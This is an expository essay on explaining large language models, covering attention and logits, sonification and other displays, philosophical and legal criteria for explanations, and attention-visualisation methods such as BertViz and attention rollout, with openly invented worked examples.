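# Explaining large language models: what counts as an explanation, and where sonification fits

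## How a language model produces text, and what a display of it shows

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. When a model has been published, engineers can inspect every number in that calculation, but the numbers alone don't explain why the model gave a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI try to use them to develop an explanation that someone can test against how the model behaves.

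Most explanations of language models use visuals such as words with coloured backgrounds, bar charts and grids, but a few researchers have tried sound. Sonification is the systematic and reproducible conversion of data into non-speech sound, as in the clicks of a Geiger counter. Whether it can help explain a language model depends on which data are converted, and judging that requires some knowledge of where the data come from.

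### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers learned during training. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. For the word "bank", the list starts out much the same in any sentence. Some layers later, it differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans, because the layers have added information from the other tokens.

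Attention is the part of a layer that brings this information in. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the usual formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, which covers all tokens at once. For a single token it works like this. The model multiplies the token's hidden state by three tables of learned numbers and gets three new lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. It multiplies the query, entry by entry, with the key of each token so far (the current one included), adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the list's length d. That gives one score per token, sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

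wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The share wⱼ is the attention weight. The token's update is the weighted sum of the values, w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. One such calculation is an attention head, and a layer runs many heads side by side, each with its own tables. (The word "attention" suggests a mind that concentrates on something. The thing itself is a weighted average.)

Suppose the text "The keys to the cabinet" is split into five tokens. All numbers about this sentence, here and later, are invented. One attention head computes the scores 0.69, 2.40, 0, 0 and 1.61 for the last token, "cabinet". Their exponentials are about 2, 11, 1, 1 and 5. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives attention weights of 0.10 for "The", 0.55 for "keys", 0.05 each for "to" and "the", and 0.25 for "cabinet" itself.

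After attention, each layer applies a small feed-forward network (also called an MLP) to each token separately. After the final layer, the model compares the last token's hidden state with a learned list of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Why "are" rather than "is"?

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.60 after "The keys to the cabinet", and "is" 0.10. The remaining 0.30 is spread over "were", "door" and thousands of other tokens. Softmax divides each exponentiated logit by the same total, so the total cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, and 0.60/0.10 = exp(logit of "are" − logit of "is"). The logit difference is therefore ln 6, or about 1.8. This difference is convenient to explain because it doesn't depend on the logits of the other tokens.

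Another common measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, in bits when the base is 2. Here "are" has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and "is" 3.32. The gap of 2.58 bits is the earlier logit difference, ln 6, in another unit. If a change to the text halved both probabilities, to 0.30 and 0.05, and "were" gained what they lost, the surprisal of "are" would rise by one bit while the logit difference stayed the same. Two people could then correctly report different results, depending on which measure they tracked.

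The sentence about "the keys to the cabinet" comes from linguistics. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses it to explain agreement attraction, in which a noun near the verb interferes with agreement. Here the verb should agree with "keys", but "cabinet" is closer to it and is singular. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a 1991 experiment by Bock and Miller in which speakers who heard "the key to the cabinets" often continued with "are". People have less trouble when the subject is plural. According to *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), attraction appears reliably only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical.

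Results for language models are mixed. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports an error rate of 6.78% for an early next-word predictor in 2016, and near-perfect results for BERT, a later and quite small model from Google, even with several distracting nouns. The comparison isn't quite fair, because BERT fills gaps and can use the words on both sides. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) cites several studies in which performance drops when a distracting noun intervenes, and suggests that models may rely on narrower patterns or surface shortcuts instead of a general rule.

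"Are" is correct, and a model could produce it either by tracking the grammatical subject or by matching the verb to the first noun. Neither the output nor any picture of it shows which method the model used. A different text, such as "Beside the keys the cabinet", could show this, because tracking the subject gives "is" and matching the first noun gives "are".

### The quantity and the display

Anyone who wants to show what happened in the calculation has to decide which quantity to compute and, separately, how to present it. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviews 50 papers and keeps these decisions apart. It treats deriving an explanation as mathematical work and presenting it as design work. Attention weights, for instance, can be shown to the user as raw scores or as a heat map. In practice, a given type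 of quantity tends to come with a given type of display. Of the 50 papers, 29 scored the importance of input features, and all 29 showed the scores with highlighting or a similar heat map, so a newcomer to that literature could mistake the heat map for the method.

The five invented attention weights make the separation easy to see. Each weight is played as a note above middle C, higher by 20 semitones times the weight.

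| Token | Attention weight | Heat map (strength of the red) | Bar chart (length) | Sound (note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 10% | 1 cm | D |
| keys | 0.55 | 55% | 5.5 cm | B |
| to | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 cm | C sharp |
| the | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 cm | C sharp |
| cabinet | 0.25 | 25% | 2.5 cm | F |

A listener with a good ear who knew the rule could write down the weights from the tune. A sentence could also describe the weights, though without their exact values: "This head drew mainly on 'keys', and after that on 'cabinet'." None of the four displays shows whether the model would have given "is" without that 0.55, because the row of weights doesn't contain that information. If the row instead held, for each word, the change in the logit difference when an experimenter replaces that word, all four displays, including the tune, would carry evidence about causes without being redesigned.

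The form of the display still matters. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences with words shaded in red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. The shades were random, so they didn't reflect any model's reasoning. Shade affected the ratings most, as it should, but ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight characters, plausibly because a longer word gets a bigger patch of colour. When the researchers used bars instead of shading, the effect of word length disappeared.

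*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the table above. The study showed ten people one set of feature attributions (scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output) from a BERT text classifier as heat maps, as sentences from a fixed template, and as sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote from the scores. The participants then guessed which label the classifier had given. For news topics, they were right 79.8% of the time with heat maps, 79.5% with the template and 77.6% with GPT-3.5, though they rated the GPT-3.5 sentences easiest to understand. For film reviews, the GPT-3.5 sentences also led to the highest accuracy, 94%. With ten participants, a two-point gap is weak evidence of a difference. It is more informative that one GPT-3.5 sentence changed "good premise" to "bad premise", and that 90% of those about news added associations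 between words and topics that the scores did not supply. A display can therefore lose information, and one that a second language model writes can also add information that is not evidence about the first model. Readers may still like these additions, which is why researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness to the process behind the output.

### Three words without fixed meanings

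The field's terminology is inconsistent, including for this distinction. In the older usage that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe, interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow a model's workings without further processing, as with a small decision tree, while explainability means using extra methods because the model is too complex for that. They add that many authors use the two words interchangeably. For language models, they use "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the inner workings and "local explainability" for work on a particular prediction. But Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, classify the scoring of input features as "traditional interpretability", so the same method can have different labels in different overviews.

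Some of the variation in terminology is professional habit. Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022) observe in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* that designers of visualizations prefer "explainability", while machine-learning researchers, statisticians and mathematicians prefer "interpretability". "Transparency" is an even looser term. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) define explainability as the ability to make a model's internal logic and outputs understandable to humans, and treat transparency as something explainability helps achieve. Readers can learn more from what an author computed than from which of the three words is in the title.

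### How many numbers there are

Five weights fit in a table, but a real model produces many more numbers. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and researchers still like its smallest version because it is easy to handle. That version has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, which makes 9,216 numbers for a single token, not counting anything inside the layers. It also has 144 attention heads, and it outputs 50,257 probabilities, one for each entry in the vocabulary.

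Large open models produce far more numbers per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, which makes 437,248 numbers per token if one counts a single list per layer. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the learned numbers) and uses 49 billion of them to process any one token. Its vocabulary has 129,280 entries, according to the configuration file that SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes. The counts are higher still inside the layers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, each with 64 heads and 28,672 units in its feed-forward network. That makes about 2.3 million unit activations per token and 5,120 heads, each with a weight for every token so far. The thousandth token alone therefore has over five million attention weights.

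A token's hidden states contain too many values to play in a practical length of time. At ten notes a second, those of one GPT-2 token would take about a quarter of an hour, and those of one DeepSeek-V4-Pro token a little over twelve hours. A heat map of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro values would fit on an ordinary full-HD screen, with 437,248 cells filling about a fifth of the pixels, but nobody could read it. For either display, somebody first has to discard nearly all the values, by choosing a head, averaging over layers or keeping only the top scores. That choice is part of defining the quantity to be displayed, and it can decide the answer before anything is played or drawn.

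Some newer models have no attention weight for each earlier token. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, traced 59 model releases and found that makers increasingly mix mechanisms within one model. Sparse attention uses a selected subset of the earlier text. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro compress that text by a factor of 4 and then select 1,024 of the compressed entries, so a cell in an attention map would no longer stand for a word. Linear attention and state space models compress all the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, from which the model can't retrieve single tokens. One can sometimes still work out how much an earlier token contributed. For the state space model Mamba-2, Tan and colleagues write the contribution as a match between what was written to memory and what is read from it, multiplied by the decay in between. But Jamba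 has roughly one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, so a conventional attention map covers about an eighth of these layers. Full token-by-token retrieval persists among the strongest open models they compared.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The attention weight of 0.55 on "keys" shows what one head computed. It supports a guess that "keys" matters to the verb, and Cirillo and colleagues likewise say that methods that only observe a model's activations are sources of hypotheses. Changing "keys" to "key" in the text and measuring the logit difference shows that the output depends on the word, but not how the word affects it. Changing a hidden state partway through the calculation tests how the effect travels through the model, but only for this text and this change. If the model writes that it chose "are" because "keys" is plural, that explanation is also output.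 It becomes evidence when someone changes the factor it names and the answer changes as the explanation implies. Experiments with people show how much of this a reader or listener understands, and a tune needs to be compared with a heat map in such experiments.

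## What counts as an explanation: the conceptual arguments

Philosophical accounts of explanation predate language models, and they disagree about what would explain why a model predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Computer scientists, a standards agency and the European courts have since added their own requirements. Much of this comes down to five questions to ask about any method, whatever form its results take.

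### Deriving the output from a law

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deductive argument whose conclusion is the event being explained. The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a general law (summarized in *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). One such law is that gases expand when heated at constant pressure. It may also be true that everyone on a certain school board is bald, but only by coincidence, so it doesn't explain why any member is bald.

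The argument for "are" might have two premises: the model always gives the higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject, and the subject, "keys", is plural. It follows that the model gives the higher probability to "are", but the first premise is probably false, since models do make agreement errors. Changing "always" to "nearly always" may make the premise true, but then the conclusion no longer follows.

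For every input, the logits are the result of the model's arithmetic, and this law has no exceptions. Together with the parameters and the five tokens, it entails the preference for "are". This argument meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but in a large model it involves billions of multiplications and leaves the preference as puzzling as before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this gap between knowing the arithmetic and understanding the system the strange thing about the field.

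Derivations can also run in the wrong direction. One can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, someone who knows the agreement rule and sees a correct "are" can deduce that the subject is plural, but the verb didn't make it plural.

### Changing the cause

In James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), one factor explains another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must affect the second factor only through the first. Lengthening the flagpole would lengthen its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp would not change the pole, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. On this account, a good explanation lets people work out how the outcome would have differed under various changes.

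*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review drawing on more than 250 publications about how people explain things, recommends Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition of an actual cause. Informally, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if the facts and the event both occurred, some other values for those facts would have prevented the event, and the set contains nothing irrelevant. For example, the candidate cause could be the plural form of "keys", and the event could be the model's preference for "are" over "is". Both occurred. If replacing "keys" with "key" lowers the probability of "are" from 0.60 to 0.08 and raises that of "is" from 0.10 to 0.56, the logit difference goes from 1.8 to −1.9. The preference reverses, so the plural form is a cause. The plural form together with the first "The" is not a cause if the preference would have reversed without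 changing "The", because "The" is then irrelevant.

The swap changes more than one thing. "Key" is also a shorter word, and "the key to" often introduces something figurative, such as success. Testing other noun pairs would help rule out these side effects. A bigger problem is that the swap can't show whether the model tracks the subject or matches the first noun, since both rules would produce "are". Anyone claiming that an explanation "survives intervention" therefore needs to list the interventions.

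### Rather than what, and for whom?

Miller's main conclusion from the social sciences is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the event the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. The question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has several possible foils. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for either action.

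In a language model, the choice of foil determines which probabilities to compare. Suppose swapping "keys" for "key" lowered the probability of "were" from 0.12 to 0.016, and "are" was five times as probable as "were" both before and after the swap. The plural noun then explains why the model preferred "are" to "is", but not why it preferred "are" to "were". The explanation for that would have to involve tense, and might lie in an earlier sentence. A score for how much "keys" contributed to the probability of "are" mixes these two questions with a third, why the next word was a verb.

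A foil can make explaining easier. In Miller's example of a program that classifies pictures of arthropods, six legs are enough to explain why the program answered "beetle" rather than "spider", although bees and flies also have six. Without a foil, the explanation would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers. Some philosophers object that not every why-question has a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity how a fact came about, and then want the whole chain of causes. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles agreement in general may well be asking that kind of question.

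Miller also argues that explanations are selective and social. People pick one or two causes from many, with some bias, and fit them to what they think the other person already believes. He adds that citing a probability is usually less effective than citing a cause, which counts against "because 'are' had 60%" as an answer. He therefore concludes that extracting a causal chain and showing it to someone is attribution, but not necessarily explanation. For most AI models, he thinks it unreasonable to expect lay users to interpret such a chain "no matter how it is presented", which would include playing it as sound. This prediction about users needs testing. Miller's evidence is mostly about everyday explanations between people, and an engineer looking for a fault may want the same chain that a customer can't use.

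### Convincing or correct

Emphasizing the listener has a risk. Miller writes in his review that if an explanation is meant to make a person trust a system, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better than the true cause. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a possible result. A judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the program reached the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

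The explanation "The subject is 'keys', which is plural" is highly plausible, and it is also true as a statement about English grammar. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, therefore treats truthfulness, or agreement with external facts, as a separate property of explanations for language models. That explanation would be just as true if the model had matched the verb to the first noun or picked a verb form at random.

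Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation shouldn't count as evidence of its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Correct answers supplied by people shouldn't count either, since a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. Even when an explanation helps users perform better at a task, that doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the heat maps that highlight words, distrust the ones that highlight punctuation, and make better decisions, although every heat map misrepresented the model. The same could happen with sound if a system played a pleasant chord for right answers and a harsh one for wrong answers.

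It is harder to say what a faithful explanation has to match. Two models can make the same predictions but reason differently, just as two programs can sort every list correctly, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list and merging the parts. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg find that researchers' tests rest on unstated assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer closely match the model's own. The stricter second definition applies only to explanations detailed enough to imply such values, which excludes a row of five word scores, however it is displayed.

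We can't expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful. It is an approximation, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, instead of rejecting it because of one counterexample. This seems to me a sensible rule for research, as long as each claim of faithfulness states the range it covers.

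### Criteria written for AI

Computer scientists have proposed their own criteria. Zachary Lipton (not the philosopher Peter Lipton) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people use "interpretable" for several properties. A model may be simple enough for a person to work through the whole calculation. Its parts may each have an intuitive meaning, or its training procedure may be well understood. Or the model may be opaque but come with explanations produced afterwards, such as sentences, pictures or examples of similar inputs. Nearly all the explanations available for large language models are of this last kind.

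Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), distinguished three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do:

| Level | Who and what | An example with verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, at their real task | Editors look for agreement errors in a model's drafts, with and without explanations |
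| Human-grounded | Any people, at a simplified task | Volunteers see a text and an explanation, and guess whether the model gave "are" or "is" |
| Functionally grounded | No people, only a calculation | A program removes the highest-scoring word and measures the logit difference |

Tests without people are cheap, but they matter to users only if doing well on them correlates with doing well on the real task. In the guessing task, called forward simulation, people can sometimes guess correctly without using the explanation. Anyone who speaks English will guess "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", for example. The test becomes informative when it includes texts that the model gets wrong.

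In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US standards agency NIST proposes that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, and that they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. This principle applies more to the system than to the explanation. NIST treats understanding and accuracy as separate requirements, much as Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausibility from faithfulness.

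### Two explanations that both fit

None of these criteria determines which explanation to prefer when two pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed apparently valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for reasons to prefer one explanation to another, which they call explanatory virtues.

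Before explanations can be compared, each must meet four conditions. It must concern the model and not the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the model, trace a chain of causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. The first condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 10%, and the program that picks the next token draws at random according to the model's probabilities. When the program picks "is", the random draw explains that choice, and no study of the model's hidden states will find that explanation.

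Several of the virtues have formulas. Accuracy is P(x_T | E), the probability that explanation E gives to the data available when researchers devised it. Fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability that E gives to data that come in later. Suppose one explanation says that the model's verb agrees with the subject, another says that it agrees with the first noun, and each gives a probability of 0.9 to the verb form it predicts. After ten sentences that begin like "The keys to the cabinet", all continued with the expected verb form, both explanations have an accuracy of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Then the model continues "Beside the keys the cabinet" with "is". On this new sentence, the subject explanation has a fruitfulness of 0.9 and the first-noun explanation has 0.1.

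A defender of the first-noun explanation could add "except after 'beside'". Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a formula for this too, based on the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises log(accuracy) − complexity. The exception improves the fit to the new sentence by log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits, but singling out one word from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 adds about 15.6 bits of complexity. It would take at least five such sentences before the exception raised the score, and the subject explanation covers them without added complexity.

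The sum is neat because the example uses a convenient measure of complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and they consider it an open question which one is right for interpretability. They also rate four families of methods and find that most neglect general laws and rarely explain several behaviours with the same parts. The approach they find most promising, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the model's performance. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees like this for much larger models.

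### Does anyone need an explanation?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people mostly want it for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. She says researchers have mistaken interpretability, which is one possible solution, for the problem itself. There may be other solutions. For example, one can find out whether a system discriminates by comparing its decisions across groups of people, without knowing anything about its hidden states.

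She has a point about agreement errors. A publisher who wants correct verbs can test the model on ten thousand sentences and count the mistakes. An explanation becomes useful when the publisher needs to know how the model will handle sentences unlike those in the test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model without explanations to an oracle, which one can believe only because of its record. A record is evidence about familiar cases, and how far it extends to new ones depends on what produced it. But this reply works only if the explanation predicts new cases better than the record does, which one can check.

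Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation made for a black box model afterwards can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can follow directly. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

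Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "interpretable by design" is only a claim until someone has tested it. They give the example of attention, which some researchers considered inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on whether it is faithful. Rudin's proposal also applies to fewer cases than her title suggests. A list of rules can replace a score computed from a few columns of data, but it can't continue an arbitrary text. Her argument applies in full where a language model does a job a list of rules could do, such as sorting loan applications by income and debt.

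In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher argues that an explanation doesn't have to be completely faithful to be good. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why a sealed container bursts in a fire. Fleisher argues that a simplified model of an AI system can give genuine understanding in the same way. His view conflicts with that of Herrera, who says that a faithful explanation avoids simplification, and is closer to that of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who regard good explanations as a kind of compression.

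The comparison with gases also shows that a simplified explanation should come with a description of when it fails. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, at high pressures and low temperatures, and can correct for it. "The model follows the subject" could be a useful idealization if it came with a similar warning, for instance that it becomes unreliable when three nouns come between the subject and the verb. Without that warning, a user can't tell a helpful simplification from a mistake.

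### What European law requires

A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The ruling applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. It would cover loan refusals that a bank let a language model make on its own, but not a chatbot's choice of verb.

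The Court held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, so Hempel and Oppenheim's derivation from the arithmetic would also fail it. The company can't refuse to explain the calculation because it is complex. The Court suggested that the company could comply by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to Woodward's test. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

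The right exists because people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. Krishnan could accept this, since it makes explanation a means to an end. This purpose also requires the explanation to be faithful, because CK could hardly contest a refusal with information that described her as a good credit risk. A recital of the GDPR calls for clear and plain language and, "additionally, where appropriate, visualisation", so a picture supplements the explanation rather than replacing it.

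Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. They can ask the organization for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. Its standard is modest, because an organization could describe the system's role without describing anything that happened inside the system.

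On the wording of the Act, Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the general date of application. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the obligations in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the general date stayed the same except for provisions with dates of their own, according to the privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026). However, Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so an organization could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

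### Five questions for any method

The judges, philosophers and computer scientists share enough concerns to yield a short list of questions about an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg, NIST and the Court's words "actually applied" all raise the question of faithfulness. Miller asks for a contrast and Woodward for intervention. Miller, NIST and the Court all want the audience to understand the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's highest level of evaluation and Krishnan's criticism both raise the question of what the explanation is good for.

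| Question | A good sign for "are" rather than "is" | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | If it names the subject, the model's internal values do track the subject | Quantity |
| Does it answer a contrast? | It concerns the difference between "are" and "is", not "are" alone | Quantity |
| Does it survive intervention? | "Key" for "keys" gives "is", and so does "Beside the keys the cabinet" | Quantity |
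| Can its audience understand it? | A reader can say which change to the text would give "is" | Quantity, display and audience |
| Does it help with a task? | An editor catches more of the model's errors with it than without it | Quantity, display, audience and task |

An explanation can do well on some of the questions and poorly on others. The heat map of random words and punctuation helps with a task but is unfaithful. The full arithmetic is faithful, but nobody can understand it. Intervention provides evidence of faithfulness, but a wrong account of the inner workings can still predict the effect of every change an experimenter happens to try.

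We can't answer any of the first three questions from a display alone, because it can't show more than the quantity it presents. If a model that follows the subject and one that follows the first noun had the same five attention weights in some head, playing those weights would produce the same tune for both. A designer can make a contrast easier to hear, for example by playing a note for "are" and then one for "is", but only after somebody has computed both values.

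Understanding depends on the display, but a test of understanding has to measure what people learned about the model. Schuff and colleagues had crowdworkers rate words that were shaded at random. The crowdworkers mostly read the shading correctly, but they learned nothing about a model because the shading contained no information about one. The question "Which word was loudest?" would have the same weakness in a listening test.

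The question about tasks is the only one on which a display could succeed by itself. A random tune after every answer might make an editor pause, reread the sentence and notice a wrong verb. The tune would help the editor without explaining anything. An experimenter can detect this effect by giving a comparison group tunes made from shuffled scores. If both groups catch the same number of errors, the scores did not help.

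## Observational evidence: attention maps, probes and vocabulary readouts

The simplest way to study what happens inside a language model is to run it on a text and record the numbers it computes without changing them. Attention weights show how much each head took from each token. Researchers find out what information is available at a given layer by training a small classifier on the hidden states or by translating them into words. None of these methods shows that the output depended on a particular weight or piece of information, because they don't change anything in the model. Much of the research on them since 2019 has examined how much this limitation matters.

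### Pictures of attention

For one head and a text of five tokens, the attention weights form a five-by-five table. The usual display is a heat map of this table. *AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) traces this display back to machine translation in 2014. For text classifiers, designers often shade the words of the document instead. Another display puts the words in two columns and joins them with lines that are thicker for larger weights.

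BertViz, a tool that Jesse Vig described in 2019, uses such lines in two of its views. The head view gives each head of a layer its own colour. The model view has a small diagram for every head in every layer, which makes 144 diagrams for the smallest GPT-2. A third view, the neuron view, shows how a single weight is computed by colouring the entries of the query and the key, their products, and the result of the softmax. A user could use it to follow the arithmetic behind the weight of 0.55 on "keys".

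AttViz is a web tool that shows a narrower quantity, the attention weight from each token to itself. This gives one number per token and head, which fits under the text. Users can also plot the mean or the maximum over all heads, which can differ widely. If one of twelve heads gives a token 0.90 and the other eleven each give it 0.02, the maximum is 0.90 but the mean is 0.09.

To demonstrate the tool, Škrlj and colleagues trained BERT to sort BBC news into five topics, which it did with 96% accuracy. In a segment about business, "trillion", "uk" and "total" had high weights. These are plausible words for a business story, but the demonstration didn't test whether deleting them changed the predicted topic. "Uk" also stood out in a segment that the model classified as politics, so its high weight can't explain why the model chose one topic rather than the other.

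### Tracing attention back to the input

Attention maps of the upper layers can also mislead, because by then the hidden state of "cabinet" already contains information from "keys". A head that puts its weight on "cabinet" may therefore be fetching information about "keys". In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout, a way to trace the attention weights back to the input tokens.

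Let V stand for the hidden states that enter a layer and W for the layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads. The layer doesn't replace the old hidden states with the weighted sums. It adds the sums to them, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Ignoring the tables that produce the values, the result is V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, which gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. Each row of W + I adds up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve everything:

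A = 0.5W + 0.5I

They then multiply these tables, from the last layer down to the first. Each entry of the product is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input token to a position in the last layer. A path's weight is found by multiplying the weights along it.

Two tokens and two layers are enough to see this at work. In a GPT-type model the first token can draw only on itself, so its row is always (1, 0). Suppose the second token's weights on the first token and on itself are 0.8 and 0.2 in layer 1, and 0.4 and 0.6 in layer 2. Mixing half and half with the identity turns these rows into (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). Token 1 then reaches the second position by two paths, and token 2 by one:

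Token 1: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

Token 2: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

A heat map of the last layer alone would show 0.40 for token 1, making it look less important than the other token, but rollout reverses the order. This result depends heavily on the assumption that attention contributes half of each new hidden state. If it contributed a tenth, token 1 would get 0.12. Abnar and Zuidema also describe a variant, attention flow, which treats the mixed weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the top. In this example, attention flow gives the two tokens equal scores.

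| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, last layer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Raw weights, multiplied without the identity | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Attention rollout | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Attention flow | 0.60 | 0.60 |

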